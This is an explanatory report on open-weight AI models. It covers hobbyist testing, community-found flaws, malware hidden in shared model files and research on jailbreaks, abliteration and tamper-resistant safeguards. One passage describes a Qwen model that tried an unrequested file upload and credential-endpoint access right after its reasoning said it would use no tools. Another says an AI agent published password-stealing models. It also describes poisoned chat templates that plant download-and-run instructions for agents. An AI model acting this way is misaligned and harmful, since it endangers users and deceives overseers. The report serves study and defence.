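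In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed models by six to seven months in cyber ability. If that gap holds, in about half a year people will be able to download a model with the cyber skills that a closed developer restricts today.

Tests of single models may also underestimate what people can do with several. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* describes a test in which models try to break into ten kinds of simulated system, such as a shop or a bank. It reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro alone was no real advance on existing open models, but that combining it with GLM 5.1 was. The smaller v4 Flash didn't complete any attacks. Hobbyists often switch between models, so they might well find useful combinations that a standard evaluation would miss.

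Computing power matters because the test uses budgets of 5 and 25 million tokens. Willison ran a compressed 27-billion-parameter model on his own hardware at about 25 tokens a second, a speed at which writing 25 million tokens would take 11 days. In practice, much of the budget is text the model reads, which takes less time than writing, but a full set of tests would still occupy a home machine for weeks.

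### Are hobbyists' models too small to be dangerous?

About 41% of the uncensored repositories on Hugging Face hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The strongest open models are far larger. Willison lists GLM-5.2 at 753 billion parameters and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 2.8 trillion. GLM-5.2's files take up 1.51 terabytes, and even at 4 bits per parameter the model would need about 377 gigabytes of memory, three times what a top-end laptop has.

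This suggests that much of the supply of uncensored models is well below the level that worries risk assessors. It also limits what hobbyists can discover, because someone who tests an 8-billion-parameter model at home can't learn much about what a model a hundred times larger could do in a laboratory or a hacking operation.

But size is a less reliable guide to ability than it used to be. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, released in August 2026, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index of general ability, one point behind GLM-5.2. It has about a twenty-eighth of GLM-5.2's parameters, and Willison considers 27 billion an excellent size for a reasonably powerful laptop. The index doesn't measure skill at cyberattacks, so the gap there may be wider. Still, it took only two months for a laptop-sized model to nearly match the general score of what CAISI had called probably the most capable open-weight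 model.

People without powerful hardware can also use hosted services, some of which now offer large models with their safeguards removed. This helps both would-be testers and attackers.

### One call in 100,000

A dispute from October 2026 shows how hard it is to find hidden behaviour. The Canadian AI company Cohere had been testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on a Microsoft benchmark for AI security analysts. The task was to write a rule to detect a common kind of attack, in which a computer downloads and runs a malicious script.

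In one run, according to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to send a file to a storage location in Beijing. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had, read its network settings, and then attempted the upload to Alibaba's cloud service. The file contained only a short test string, and nothing left Cohere's test environment because it had no outside connection. Just before the attempt, the model had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools.

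Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and when it reran the same prompt, the model wrote a correct rule. At a rate of exactly one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 calls (three divided by the rate) for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. A keen user who made 10,000 calls would have less than a 10% chance. At 20 seconds per call, 300,000 calls would keep one machine busy for about ten weeks, and even that might not be enough, because the actual rate was below one in 100,000.

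The rate is uncertain. If the one example Cohere published was the only one, a standard calculation puts the true rate anywhere from about one-fortieth of the observed rate to five or six times it.

Catching such an attempt also requires someone to monitor what the model does. A person who read only the model's reasoning would have missed this one, because the reasoning contained no warning. Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, notes that the incident came to light because Cohere could see the calls its system had blocked. Most home users don't record outgoing connections.

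Users may well have triggered the behaviour without noticing. Cornelißen reports more than three million downloads. If a tenth of these had led to 100 agent calls each, users would have made 30 million calls, enough for up to 300 attempts at Cohere's maximum rate. This assumes the rate is the same in ordinary use as in Cohere's tests, which nobody has shown. People who only chat with the model are in no danger from this, because it can't upload anything without tools or a network connection.

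#### What the follow-up tests add

Cohere then tried to find what triggered the behaviour. It gave the model the start of a command the model had written earlier and had it complete the rest hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of completions, the model tried to contact the internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to steal credentials.

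In another variation, Cohere added an option for saving a download, which gave the model half of a download command to complete. The model naturally supplied an address to download from, and the share of completions that contained a web address rose from 4% to 92%. The share that contained an address on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%, mostly because so many more completions contained an address at all. If both figures count completions, about one in eight completions with an address included one on the watchlist before the change, and about one in four did afterwards.

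These experiments therefore show little about how often the model would do such things unprompted. The original upload attempt is better evidence because Cohere hadn't supplied any part of the command, but it is very rare.

#### What the critics said

Franzen (2026) collected objections that appeared within hours in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*. Adam Karvonen, whose profile describes him as a researcher at Truthful AI, thought the behaviour was probably left over from training. A user who writes detection rules for a living argued that testing a harmless version of an attack is a normal part of the job. Another user, Kostas, called the action unnecessary and potentially unsafe but not necessarily malicious. The developer Eugene Cheah asked whether people would be as suspicious of a Cohere model that referred to Cohere's own training environment.

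The behavior seems most likely to be left over from training. If Alibaba trained the model in environments that used Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to produce addresses on that cloud, and Cohere accepts that this is possible. But this explanation fits the task less well than some critics suggested, because the rule was meant to detect a download followed by execution, and the model attempted an upload.

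Alibaba's own researchers had earlier reported that an agent in training opened a connection to an outside machine, although no prompt had asked for it. They traced the connection by matching firewall records to the times when the agent was using tools. That case involved a different system, but it shows that an agent can make unwanted connections without anyone planning it.

An X user posted an error message indicating that the Beijing storage location didn't exist, and Franzen got the same error. The location may have existed during Cohere's test, but a missing destination also makes deliberate data collection less plausible. The behaviour could still be harmful because, as Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) points out, somebody else could register the unused name and receive whatever other copies of the model sent there.

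Cohere also has a commercial interest in the story. It competes with Alibaba for business customers and sells models to governments. In the same post, it called for governments to set requirements on where models come from. It published no results for its own models, Meta's or DeepSeek's under the same conditions, so readers can't tell whether Qwen is unusual. It did later release the record of the run and a script. Cornelißen notes that the script only has the model continue the text from just before the web address, and that the 64 addresses it produced include Amazon and Microsoft ones.

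The closest thing to an independent replication comes from Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. According to Le Recul, Vals AI found no evidence that Qwen models maliciously contact China or try to extract sensitive data. But it did find related behaviour, including in the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, which more hobbyists can run, so the unwanted network activity probably isn't specific to Cohere's setup. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang has said the company has no proof of intent and doesn't allege it.

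Alibaba had not publicly responded by the end of October. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) said the company was not immediately available outside business hours, and The Register and VentureBeat also got no reply. Alibaba could help by checking whether the address appears in its training data and sharing the answer.

### What hobbyists can add

Hobbyists are better placed to contribute in cybersecurity than in biology. Cybersecurity tools are among the most common applications of uncensored models, and people who run local servers for fun often understand networks. They can practise legally on their own machines or in capture-the-flag contests, where players break into systems built for the purpose and find a hidden code that proves they succeeded. A hobbyist with the right skills could run a small but valid test of a modified model this way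 and publish the results.

Some people also have legitimate reasons to want a modified model for this work, since a model that refuses to discuss an attack is little help to someone trying to stop one. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert whom 何 quotes, sees clear risks in publishing such models but accepts that they help professionals investigate vulnerabilities.

Hobbyists also show what real users do to a model after its release. OpenAI had to guess how an attacker might modify gpt-oss. An assessor can now see which models people alter, how soon after release they do it, and which versions others download, then test what the popular versions can do. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai initially gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. By early October, after the weights came out, an uploader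 was advertising a version for offensive cyber operations. This helps anyone deciding how long defenders should have early access, even if the uploader tested nothing properly.

Ordinary use may also have an advantage over formal tests for loss of control. If models behave differently when they detect an evaluation, records of agents working on real files are valuable because they show behaviour outside a test. Hobbyists have plenty of these records but seldom keep them in a form others could analyse.

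Hobbyists could look for rare network behaviour by pooling their connection logs. If 3,000 people each recorded the outgoing connections from 100 agent calls, they would have the 300,000 calls needed for a 95% chance of catching something that happens once in 100,000 calls. Each person would need to block unexpected connections and note the exact model version and settings. Many people run models at home to keep their use private, so the project would probably have to collect only the destination of each blocked connection, not the conversations.

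## When have community findings led to a correction?

Outsiders' findings about open-weight models have led to corrections several times, sometimes within days. The documented cases involve faulty settings, misleading claims, missing credits and malware, but none involves a model that gave people harmful answers.

### Faulty settings in Gemma and Phi-4

The clearest cases come from Unsloth, a project run by the brothers Daniel and Michael Han that makes software for fine-tuning models. After Google released its first Gemma models in February 2024, the brothers noticed that the training error didn't come out as it should. Unsloth's *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (2024), published on 6 March, lists eight problems they found in about a week. At the time they had no revenue or funding and were asking readers for donations.

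One problem was a typo in Google's technical report, and several were rounding errors. For instance, a model needs each token's position in the text, but the software library Keras stored positions in a format so coarse that 8,190 and 8,191 both became 8,192, and the order of those two tokens was lost. Anyone could check this by repeating the rounding.

All eight fixes were in Unsloth's free notebooks by 6 March, but Hugging Face's library, which far more people used, had only one of the code fixes, and the brothers were still preparing another. Unsloth's *2x faster Gemma 2 finetuning + 63% less VRAM* (2024) describes working with Google's Gemma team and Hugging Face on bugs in Gemma 2 that July.

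Phi-4 is the best-documented case because nearly every step happened in public. Microsoft published the model's weights in early January 2025, and users soon complained of strange output. In *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, Willison recalled seeing odd markers at the end of its replies. Daniel Han downloaded the original files, ran them and saw the same thing. He explained his method step by step in Unsloth's post on Reddit's r/MachineLearning.

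A chat model ends each reply with a special marker, and the program running it stops when that marker appears. Microsoft's settings for Phi-4 named the wrong marker and also used it for padding, the filler that makes training examples equally long. Training software ignores padding, so a fine-tune of the model might never learn to stop. The settings also added the opening of the assistant's reply to every prompt, even when the program hadn't requested it. These faults were all in the settings files, so they could be fixed without changing the weights.

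Unsloth's *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes* (2025) came out on 10 January with repaired copies of the model. Reddit users tried them, and one reported better results on a private multiple-choice test. Unsloth chose which reports to display, so they are weak evidence of how much the model improved. But anyone who opened the files could see the faults.

The Microsoft employee gugarosa then proposed the repairs as an official change in *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*. One user asked whether altering the markers might make the model stop too early or produce nonsense. gugarosa replied that Microsoft was taking its time because it was testing this. Microsoft accepted the change later that month.

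The user was right to worry about the markers, but the fault that turned up was the opposite one. According to a later report on Microsoft's page for the model, the accepted fix made Phi-4 recognise only one end marker, while the model often uses another after a short answer. After "The capital of France is Paris", the model gives the unrecognised marker a probability of 72% and the recognised one 27%. A program that always picks the most likely token therefore misses the end of the reply and continues with unrelated text until it reaches a length limit. The person who reported this reproduced it in an older and a newer version of each of two programs, and proposed recognising both markers. It is unclear whether Microsoft has agreed.

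Microsoft's repair also didn't change existing fine-tunes. In the Hugging Face discussion *Unsloth Tokenizer Bug Fizes*, a user asked the maker of an abliterated Phi-4 to copy Microsoft's changes. The maker did so but hadn't yet had a chance to check the result.

Unsloth was still finding such faults in 2026. The release notes for its *v0.1.36 beta* describe bugs in training Gemma 4. With a common memory-saving technique, the training error could reach 300 to 400, when it should have been 10 to 15. Unsloth says that the bugs affected every package and that training "now works properly only in Unsloth". The claim promotes Unsloth's own software, but if it is true, people who train with other software still have the problem until its maintainers make the same fixes.

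### The renamed parts of Yi-34B

The Chinese company 01.AI released Yi-34B in November 2023. Its design matched that of Meta's Llama, except that two kinds of component had different names. Software uses these names to find the weights in a model file, so programs written for Llama couldn't find the weights for those two kinds of component.

Eric Hartford, a fine-tuner known for his uncensored models, raised the problem on Yi's Hugging Face page under the name ehartford. He asked 01.AI to adopt Llama's names and predicted that somebody would otherwise publish a renamed copy, as chargoddard did in *Yi-34B-Llama*. Richard Lin, the Yi team's open-source director, thanked Hartford, apologised, and explained that the team had renamed the parts during its experiments and forgotten to change the names back. 01.AI uploaded a compatible version on 15 November, less than two weeks after the original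 file.

By then the thread had turned into an argument about licences. One user claimed that matching Llama's format would put Yi under Meta's licence terms, which require large companies to ask Meta's permission. A maintainer of Hugging Face's library answered that its code for running such models wasn't subject to that licence, so using it wouldn't put Yi under Meta's terms.

TechNode (2023) reported 01.AI's explanation as a response to allegations, and in February 2024 the *New York Times* wrote that some of Yi's technology came from Llama. EleutherAI replied that the *Times* had misread Hartford's request. It said that the names are arbitrary labels, that Meta hadn't invented the main parts of Llama's design, and that several of EleutherAI's own early models had run into similar compatibility problems.

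The repair is consistent with EleutherAI's reading, since it renamed two components and left the weights unchanged. This was the small technical change Hartford had asked for, but it couldn't settle the separate question of whether 01.AI should have credited Meta more openly.

### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, who runs the AI start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. He called it the world's top open-source model. According to VentureBeat (2024), outsiders struggled to reproduce his benchmark scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, found that Reflection performed no better than the older Llama 3 70B and significantly worse than Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer blamed a problem with the upload, but Techzine's *Reflection 70B benchmarks were false* reports that Artificial Analysis couldn't match his scores through his private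 service either.

Shumer apologised within days. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, admitted that he could not reproduce the scores he had given Shumer, VentureBeat reported. In early October, Chaudhary published a post-mortem along with the weights, the training data, and the training and testing code.

Chaudhary had found a bug in the scoring code that inflated some results. The score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 79.7% to 70.8%, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 99.2% to 95.2%. Two other scores dropped by two or three points, and two rose slightly. The Decoder (2024) quotes Shumer conceding that the model hadn't reached the benchmarks he originally reported. Chaudhary also produced the new figures, but other people could now check them.

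A more serious accusation was that the private service had secretly passed questions to Anthropic's Claude, since some of the service's replies seemed to refer to Claude. Chaudhary could reproduce some of these replies but denied using Claude. A user of r/LocalLLaMA pointed out that publishing the weights couldn't settle this, because Chaudhary had a month to train a new model that gave the same odd replies. Another user searched the released data and found many instances of "as an AI language model", which suggests that ChatGPT may have written much of the data.

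The sceptics included professionals as well as hobbyists. Yuchen Jin, one of the most persistent, was chief technology officer of a hosting company that had worked hard to offer the model before its problems became clear.

### The Llama 4 that people couldn't download

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, a version of it held second place on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Users who tried the public version quickly noticed that it lacked the ranked version's expressive, emoji-filled style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had entered a version tuned to appeal to human voters.

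LMArena responded within days. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, the site said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena released more than 2,000 comparisons, promised to add the public version to the ranking and updated its rules. The Decoder (2025) reports that in these comparisons, the ranked version consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers. The public version later ranked below several older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

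*Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, acknowledges in Meta's defence that LMArena didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "experimental" in the name of its entry. But readers had no indication that the result didn't apply to the model they could download. Meta said only that it experiments with many variants. LMArena could correct the misleading result without Meta's help because it controlled the ranking.

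### Two missing credits in March 2026

In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten published Rakuten AI 3.0, a large model developed partly with computing support from a government programme. Rakuten said only that it had built on work from the open-source community. According to Coinlive, people found the label "deepseek_v3" in one of the model's files on Hugging Face, and the model's size also matched DeepSeek V3's.

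DeepSeek's licence allowed Rakuten to use and modify the model commercially as long as it kept DeepSeek's copyright notice. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reports that Rakuten replaced DeepSeek's licence file with its own, then added a file acknowledging DeepSeek after people complained. KOCPC treats the original omission as deliberate, but a missing file can't prove intent. The added file gives DeepSeek the credit its licence requires.

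Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched its Composer 2 model the same month without mentioning that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) credits the discovery to users who spotted references to Kimi and pressed Cursor for an explanation. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits it to Moonshot employees. If The Decoder is right, this is a weaker example of a community finding.

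Moonshot said on 20 March that Cursor was using Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger still called it a mistake not to have named the base model and promised to do so next time. Cursor also said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from Kimi, but outsiders had no obvious way to check that figure.

### Malware in shared models

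On 26 November 2026, an independent researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported that five were malicious, or about one in 655,000. All five advertised uncensored models and held files in GGUF, a single-file format that many local-model programs use. The true count is at least five, because a scan can only find tricks that its author thought to look for.

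Two of the files had a Windows trojan attached after the model's own data, in a part of the file that model-loading programs never read. The trojan can steal passwords, watch through the webcam and use an idle computer to mine cryptocurrency. It does nothing until someone runs a command to release it. The uploader changed the chat template, a small script in the file that prepares each prompt, so that the model would begin every answer with that command and some users might run it. The other three files had no trojan, but their templates could add instructions for an AI agent to download and run a script.

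KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) dates the two trojan uploads to 22 and 24 November and the template change to 26 November. Someone who inspected the template before then would have found nothing wrong with it. The same account had also created twelve empty repositories named after models people were expecting.

The five repositories had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Based on the figures in ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), 1,946 of these were for the two files with the trojan and 482 for the other three. Düzgün's article calls the downloaders victims in its headline but notes that the number of downloads isn't the number of people. Copies downloaded before 26 November contain the trojan but not the instruction that makes the model print the command. Nobody knows how many computers the trojan infected.

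All five repositories were still online on 27 November, when Düzgün published. Hugging Face had disabled them by 29 November, according to KIberblick. KIberblick then found an exact copy of one file in Ollama's library, with 173 downloads. For people who already had the files, Düzgün released a free tool to check a downloaded file and rebuild a clean copy with the same weights. KIberblick advised readers to look at the tool's code before running it, since the tool was only two days old.

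Pillar Security, a security company, had already published a report on poisoned templates in July 2025. According to TechIntelPro, Pillar had told Hugging Face and the maker of LM Studio, a program for running local models, about the problem that June. Neither classed it as a direct vulnerability, and both left it to users to vet their models. They had a reasonable case, because templates are supposed to add text to prompts and loading one doesn't infect a computer. But attackers could still use the method 17 months later, and Hugging Face's correction was limited to removing five repositories.

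An earlier case in 2026 should have been much easier to catch. On 30 March, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) described a file that was disguised as one of Alibaba's models and gave an attacker control of any computer that loaded it. The file was 10 kilobytes, about 30,000 times too small for the model it claimed to be. It had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times. Hugging Face's scanners had either passed it or not yet finished, because it used an old format that they couldn't read properly. Hugging Face removed the repository after halaali198 reported it.

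Users also raise false alarms. In *Illegal or restricted content*, Lionhearrtt flagged a 44-byte file as suspicious. The uploader explained that it was a harmless demonstration of a bug in software that reads GGUF files, clearly labelled and published with a proposed fix. Lionhearrtt apologised for not checking first. If Hugging Face had acted on the report without reading the page, it would have removed a legitimate disclosure.

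Security companies made many of the other finds. ReversingLabs reported malicious models on Hugging Face in February 2025. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* reported that a fake copy of an OpenAI release had reached the top of the trending list. The copy showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated that number. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit two patterns and looked automatically generated. Hugging Face removed that repository too.

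On 24 November 2026, the security company JFrog found that an AI agent had published fake models on Hugging Face that steal passwords and keys, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The agent infected the machine it was running on 14 seconds after the first upload. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day.

Companies like these sell protection against such attacks, so they have staff who can analyse malware and a reason to publicise it. Hobbyists can notice that a file is far too small, but few could work out what a disguised trojan does.

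### Question-and-answer sessions on r/LocalLLaMA

In 2025, r/LocalLLaMA held "ask me anything" sessions with several model developers, including Z.ai and Moonshot. In these sessions, members post questions and vote on them, and the developer's staff reply over a few hours. Ordinary users can question the people who trained a model, which is hard to do anywhere else.

However, these sessions have weaknesses as a way to report flaws. Votes affect which questions people see, so a complaint that matters to few users can disappear beneath requests for a smaller model. Nobody has to return to a question in an old Reddit thread, whereas a GitHub issue stays open until someone closes it. If a developer promises to look into a problem, other users may never learn the outcome.

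None of the corrections described here is known to have started in one of these sessions, and it is unclear whether a developer has ever acted on a safety complaint raised in one. A release note mentioning the complaint would be good evidence, but developers rarely say which user prompted a change, so some influence could easily go unrecorded.

### Which findings get corrected?

Corrections seem to follow when other people can easily reproduce a flaw, everyone agrees that it is a flaw, and a new file or code change fixes it. Successful cases alone can't establish this, because findings that nobody acted on might have met the same conditions.

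| Finding | Could outsiders reproduce it? | Did people agree it was a flaw? | Was there a simple fix? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4's wrong markers | Yes | Yes | New settings | Fixed the same month |
| Phi-4's later failure to stop | Yes | No known objection | New settings | Unclear |
| Yi-34B's renamed parts | Yes | 01.AI did, some users didn't | New names | Fixed within two weeks |
| Reflection 70B's scores | Yes | Yes, after some days | New scores and published data | Corrected after about a month |
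| Reflection 70B's suspected use of Claude | Only in part | No | None | Unresolved |
| Llama 4's ranking | Yes | LMArena did, Meta was evasive | A new entry and new rules | LMArena acted within days |
| Poisoned templates in general | Yes | No | None that was simple | Left to users |
| The five malicious repositories | Yes | Yes | Disabling them | Gone from Hugging Face within days |

The two findings that clearly did not lead to a correction each lacked at least one of the conditions. This supports the pattern, but two failures aren't many, and people are less likely to write up a complaint that had no effect.

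The second condition is too strict, however. Users quarrelled over Yi's names and Meta never fully accepted the criticism of its Llama 4 entry, but both corrections went ahead because the party in control of the file or the ranking agreed. Likewise, poisoned templates remained a problem after Pillar Security demonstrated them because the companies that could have changed how templates work didn't consider them a vulnerability.

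Public embarrassment may also explain some corrections, since heavy criticism of Reflection, Llama 4, Rakuten and Cursor gave somebody a reason to respond quickly. But it can't explain all of them, because Google, Hugging Face and Microsoft worked with Unsloth on its fixes without any scandal. Timing may matter too. The later Phi-4 report has better evidence than most of what circulated at the launch, but by then far fewer people were paying attention to the model.

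The repairs also took little work. They were changed settings, new labels, corrected scores, added credits and disabled repositories, and none required retraining a model. A flaw like the hypothetical Heron's wrong medicine dose could easily meet the first two conditions, but the developer would still have to train the error away and check that nothing else had got worse.

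## What happens to findings about weak safeguards?

Weak safeguards in an open-weight model are harder to correct than a wrong setting because the weakness is in the weights themselves. Several developers have corrected wrong settings within weeks by uploading a new file. Findings about weak safeguards mostly become research data, test questions and training examples. These may make later models safer, but it is hard to show that they changed any particular release, and they don't fix the copies people already have.

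### From researchers to hobbyists and back

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues published research on how chat models represent refusal. Hobbyists used this work to make and share models that no longer refuse. Researchers have since downloaded some of those models to study them.

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared eight public variants of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B with Meta's official chat version, scoring each out of 100 for resisting harmful requests. The official version scored 55.8. An abliterated variant scored only 1.9 points lower, while a coding variant scored 3.1 points lower and a tool-use variant 5.7 points lower. Someone who only wanted a coding assistant may therefore have ended up with weaker safeguards than someone who downloaded the abliterated model.

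These differences are small and the grading was noisy. Han and Takahashi used three AI judges, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of the results. The abliterated model also refused slightly more harmless requests than the official one, which is odd because abliteration is meant to remove refusals. Whoever made the model may have abliterated it poorly, since other researchers have measured much larger effects in other uncensored models.

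Hobbyists' models give researchers realistic test cases. The makers of two earlier safety patches had tested them on fine-tunes they trained themselves, whereas models on a hub come from people who have their own aims and often leave no record of what they did. But the developer, Meta, has no part in this exchange. Researchers publish a paper, hobbyists publish a model, and other researchers publish a paper about that model, all without any obligation to inform Meta.

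### How jailbreaks become research data

Jailbreaks are text, so researchers can collect them wherever people post them. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. The prompts came from three subreddits, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. One website, FlowGPT, supplied 405 of the jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 posted only one, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

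Most of these sources focused on ChatGPT, and none was a local-model forum. But Shen and colleagues also tested the jailbreaks on open-weight models, including ChatGLM, Vicuna and Dolly. Dolly answered 86% of the forbidden questions without any jailbreak, so a jailbreak for it would have revealed little.

Shen and colleagues reported their results to OpenAI, FlowGPT and the developers of the three open models. When they submitted the paper, only LMSYS, which made Vicuna, had acknowledged the report, although FlowGPT's security team was looking into it. So these developers heard about the jailbreaks from academics who had collected them, in some cases long after somebody first posted them. One of the five most effective jailbreaks had been online for more than 240 days.

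Researchers still use the collection. *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025), two reports on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describe a safety test of 300 prompts that combine these jailbreaks with harmful requests from HarmBench. *AprielGuard* (2025) used the collection to test a safety filter, and *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) used it to study detectors that read a model's internal activity. But people wrote these jailbreaks for the chatbots of 2023, and developers have had years to train against them, so a model that resists all of them may still fail against newer ones.

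Independent jailbreakers have also supplied research data. In early 2023 Alex Albert, then a computer science student who later joined Anthropic, created JailbreakChat, a site where people could upload jailbreaks and vote on whether they worked. Shen and colleagues took 79 jailbreaks from it. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) also used the site's jailbreaks, and treated the votes as a rough record of how well each one worked over time, because users could change their vote if a jailbreak stopped working. Votes also measure popularity, however, so they can't replace testing. The best-known independent jailbreaker today is probably the pseudonymous Pliny the Liberator, who posts jailbreaks for new models on X. Anyone compiling a dataset can copy public posts like these without contacting the author.

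Jailbreaks of closed models can also reach researchers through the developer. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks, including some that outsiders had submitted to Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays people to report flaws. Anthropic can act on such a report on its own servers before researchers reuse the jailbreak. The developer of an open-weight model could also run a bounty, but it couldn't repair the copies on other people's computers.

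### Newer collections

For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) built a system that searches Reddit (including r/LocalLLaMA), Discord, GitHub and X for new weaknesses. They collected 198 weaknesses between January and May 2025 and tested them on nine commercial models. They tested no open-weight models and found that attacks often failed to transfer from one model to another, so their results are a poor guide to the models that r/LocalLLaMA members run.

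Gasmi and colleagues argue that online communities often find weaknesses weeks or months before formal assessments do. This is plausible, and an early jailbreak called "Do Anything Now" spread widely before academics analysed it. But a single five-month sample can't show how often this happens. To find out, someone would have to compare the date of each post with the date the developer first knew of the weakness, which developers rarely publish.

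*SoK* (2025) introduced a successor, JailbreakDB, which contains 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. That is about 317 times as many prompts as Shen and colleagues found. Some of the sources are attack methods rather than communities, so software probably generated a large share of the prompts, which makes the total a poor measure of how much hobbyists have discovered.

### Training on users' jailbreaks

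Researchers have also used jailbreaks to train models. For *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a team from Ai2 and several universities searched two public collections of chatbot logs for jailbreaks that ordinary users had written without being asked to. They found nearly 17,000, which used about 5,700 distinct tactics. They had AI models combine these tactics into new examples and published WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 requests with suitable replies. It includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so that a model trained on it doesn't learn to refuse both.

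Ai2 used this material in the safety training of its Tülu 3 models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) gives some idea of the effect. The researchers altered the safety data in Ai2's published recipe and checked whether the same jailbreaks still worked. A correlation of 1 would mean two models were vulnerable to the same prompts to the same degree.

| Jailbreaks tested | Correlation with the same safety data | Correlation with different safety data |
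|---|---|---|
| 2,000 from WildJailbreak | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| 1,212 human-written ones from HarmBench | 0.77 | 0.82 |

The safety data strongly affected which WildJailbreak prompts worked, but hardly affected which human-written jailbreaks worked. This suggests that the training mostly taught the models to handle jailbreaks like those in the training set. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a correlation doesn't show how many jailbreaks succeeded, and the researchers decided to separate the two sources only after seeing the data. But it is a reason to doubt that training on past jailbreaks will stop new ones.

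Even perfect resistance to jailbreaks wouldn't protect an open-weight model from someone who changes its weights. Researchers have studied several defences against that.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

If a developer removes dangerous material from the training data, the model should have little to reveal once its refusals are gone. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. A keyword search flagged about 8% of the documents in the main training data, and both the stricter and milder versions of the filter removed them all. In a shorter final stage of training, the stricter version again removed every flagged document, while the milder one used a second AI model to keep some harmless documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the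 computing power needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with questions about related but harmless biology. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the original multiple-choice quiz, so they dropped questions that other AI models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on a version that didn't show the options together, but they matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

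The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier defences had failed within a few hundred. This is a strong result, but the retraining took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per chip per hour. Finding suitable text may be a bigger obstacle, since the research project that supplied the text and the quiz had spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests.

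Filtering training data is particularly relevant to hobbyists' uncensored models, because abliteration removes refusals without adding knowledge. An abliterated version of a well-filtered model should comply with a request for help with a biological weapon but lack the knowledge to provide it. It could still write abuse or a fraudulent email, since neither requires specialist knowledge.

The defence fails if the user supplies the missing information, for example by giving the model a scientific paper that contains the answer. Adding another defence that disrupts the model's handling of dangerous subjects stopped this at first, but O'Brien and colleagues defeated every defence they tried by combining retraining with supplied documents. They also point out that someone who can find the right document may not need a model to read it, so this failure may matter less than it seems. However, the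 model's explanation could still help someone who can't understand the document.

These models were small and had not been trained as chatbots, so a larger model might behave differently. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that a form of filtering OpenAI tried on gpt-oss was ineffective. The details of how filtering is done evidently matter, and developers rarely publish them.

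### Making safeguards harder to remove

Another approach is to train a model so that its refusals survive later changes, often by simulating those changes during training. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. The researchers subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of modification, with 40 settings for most combinations of model and modification, and scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it helped with harmful requests.

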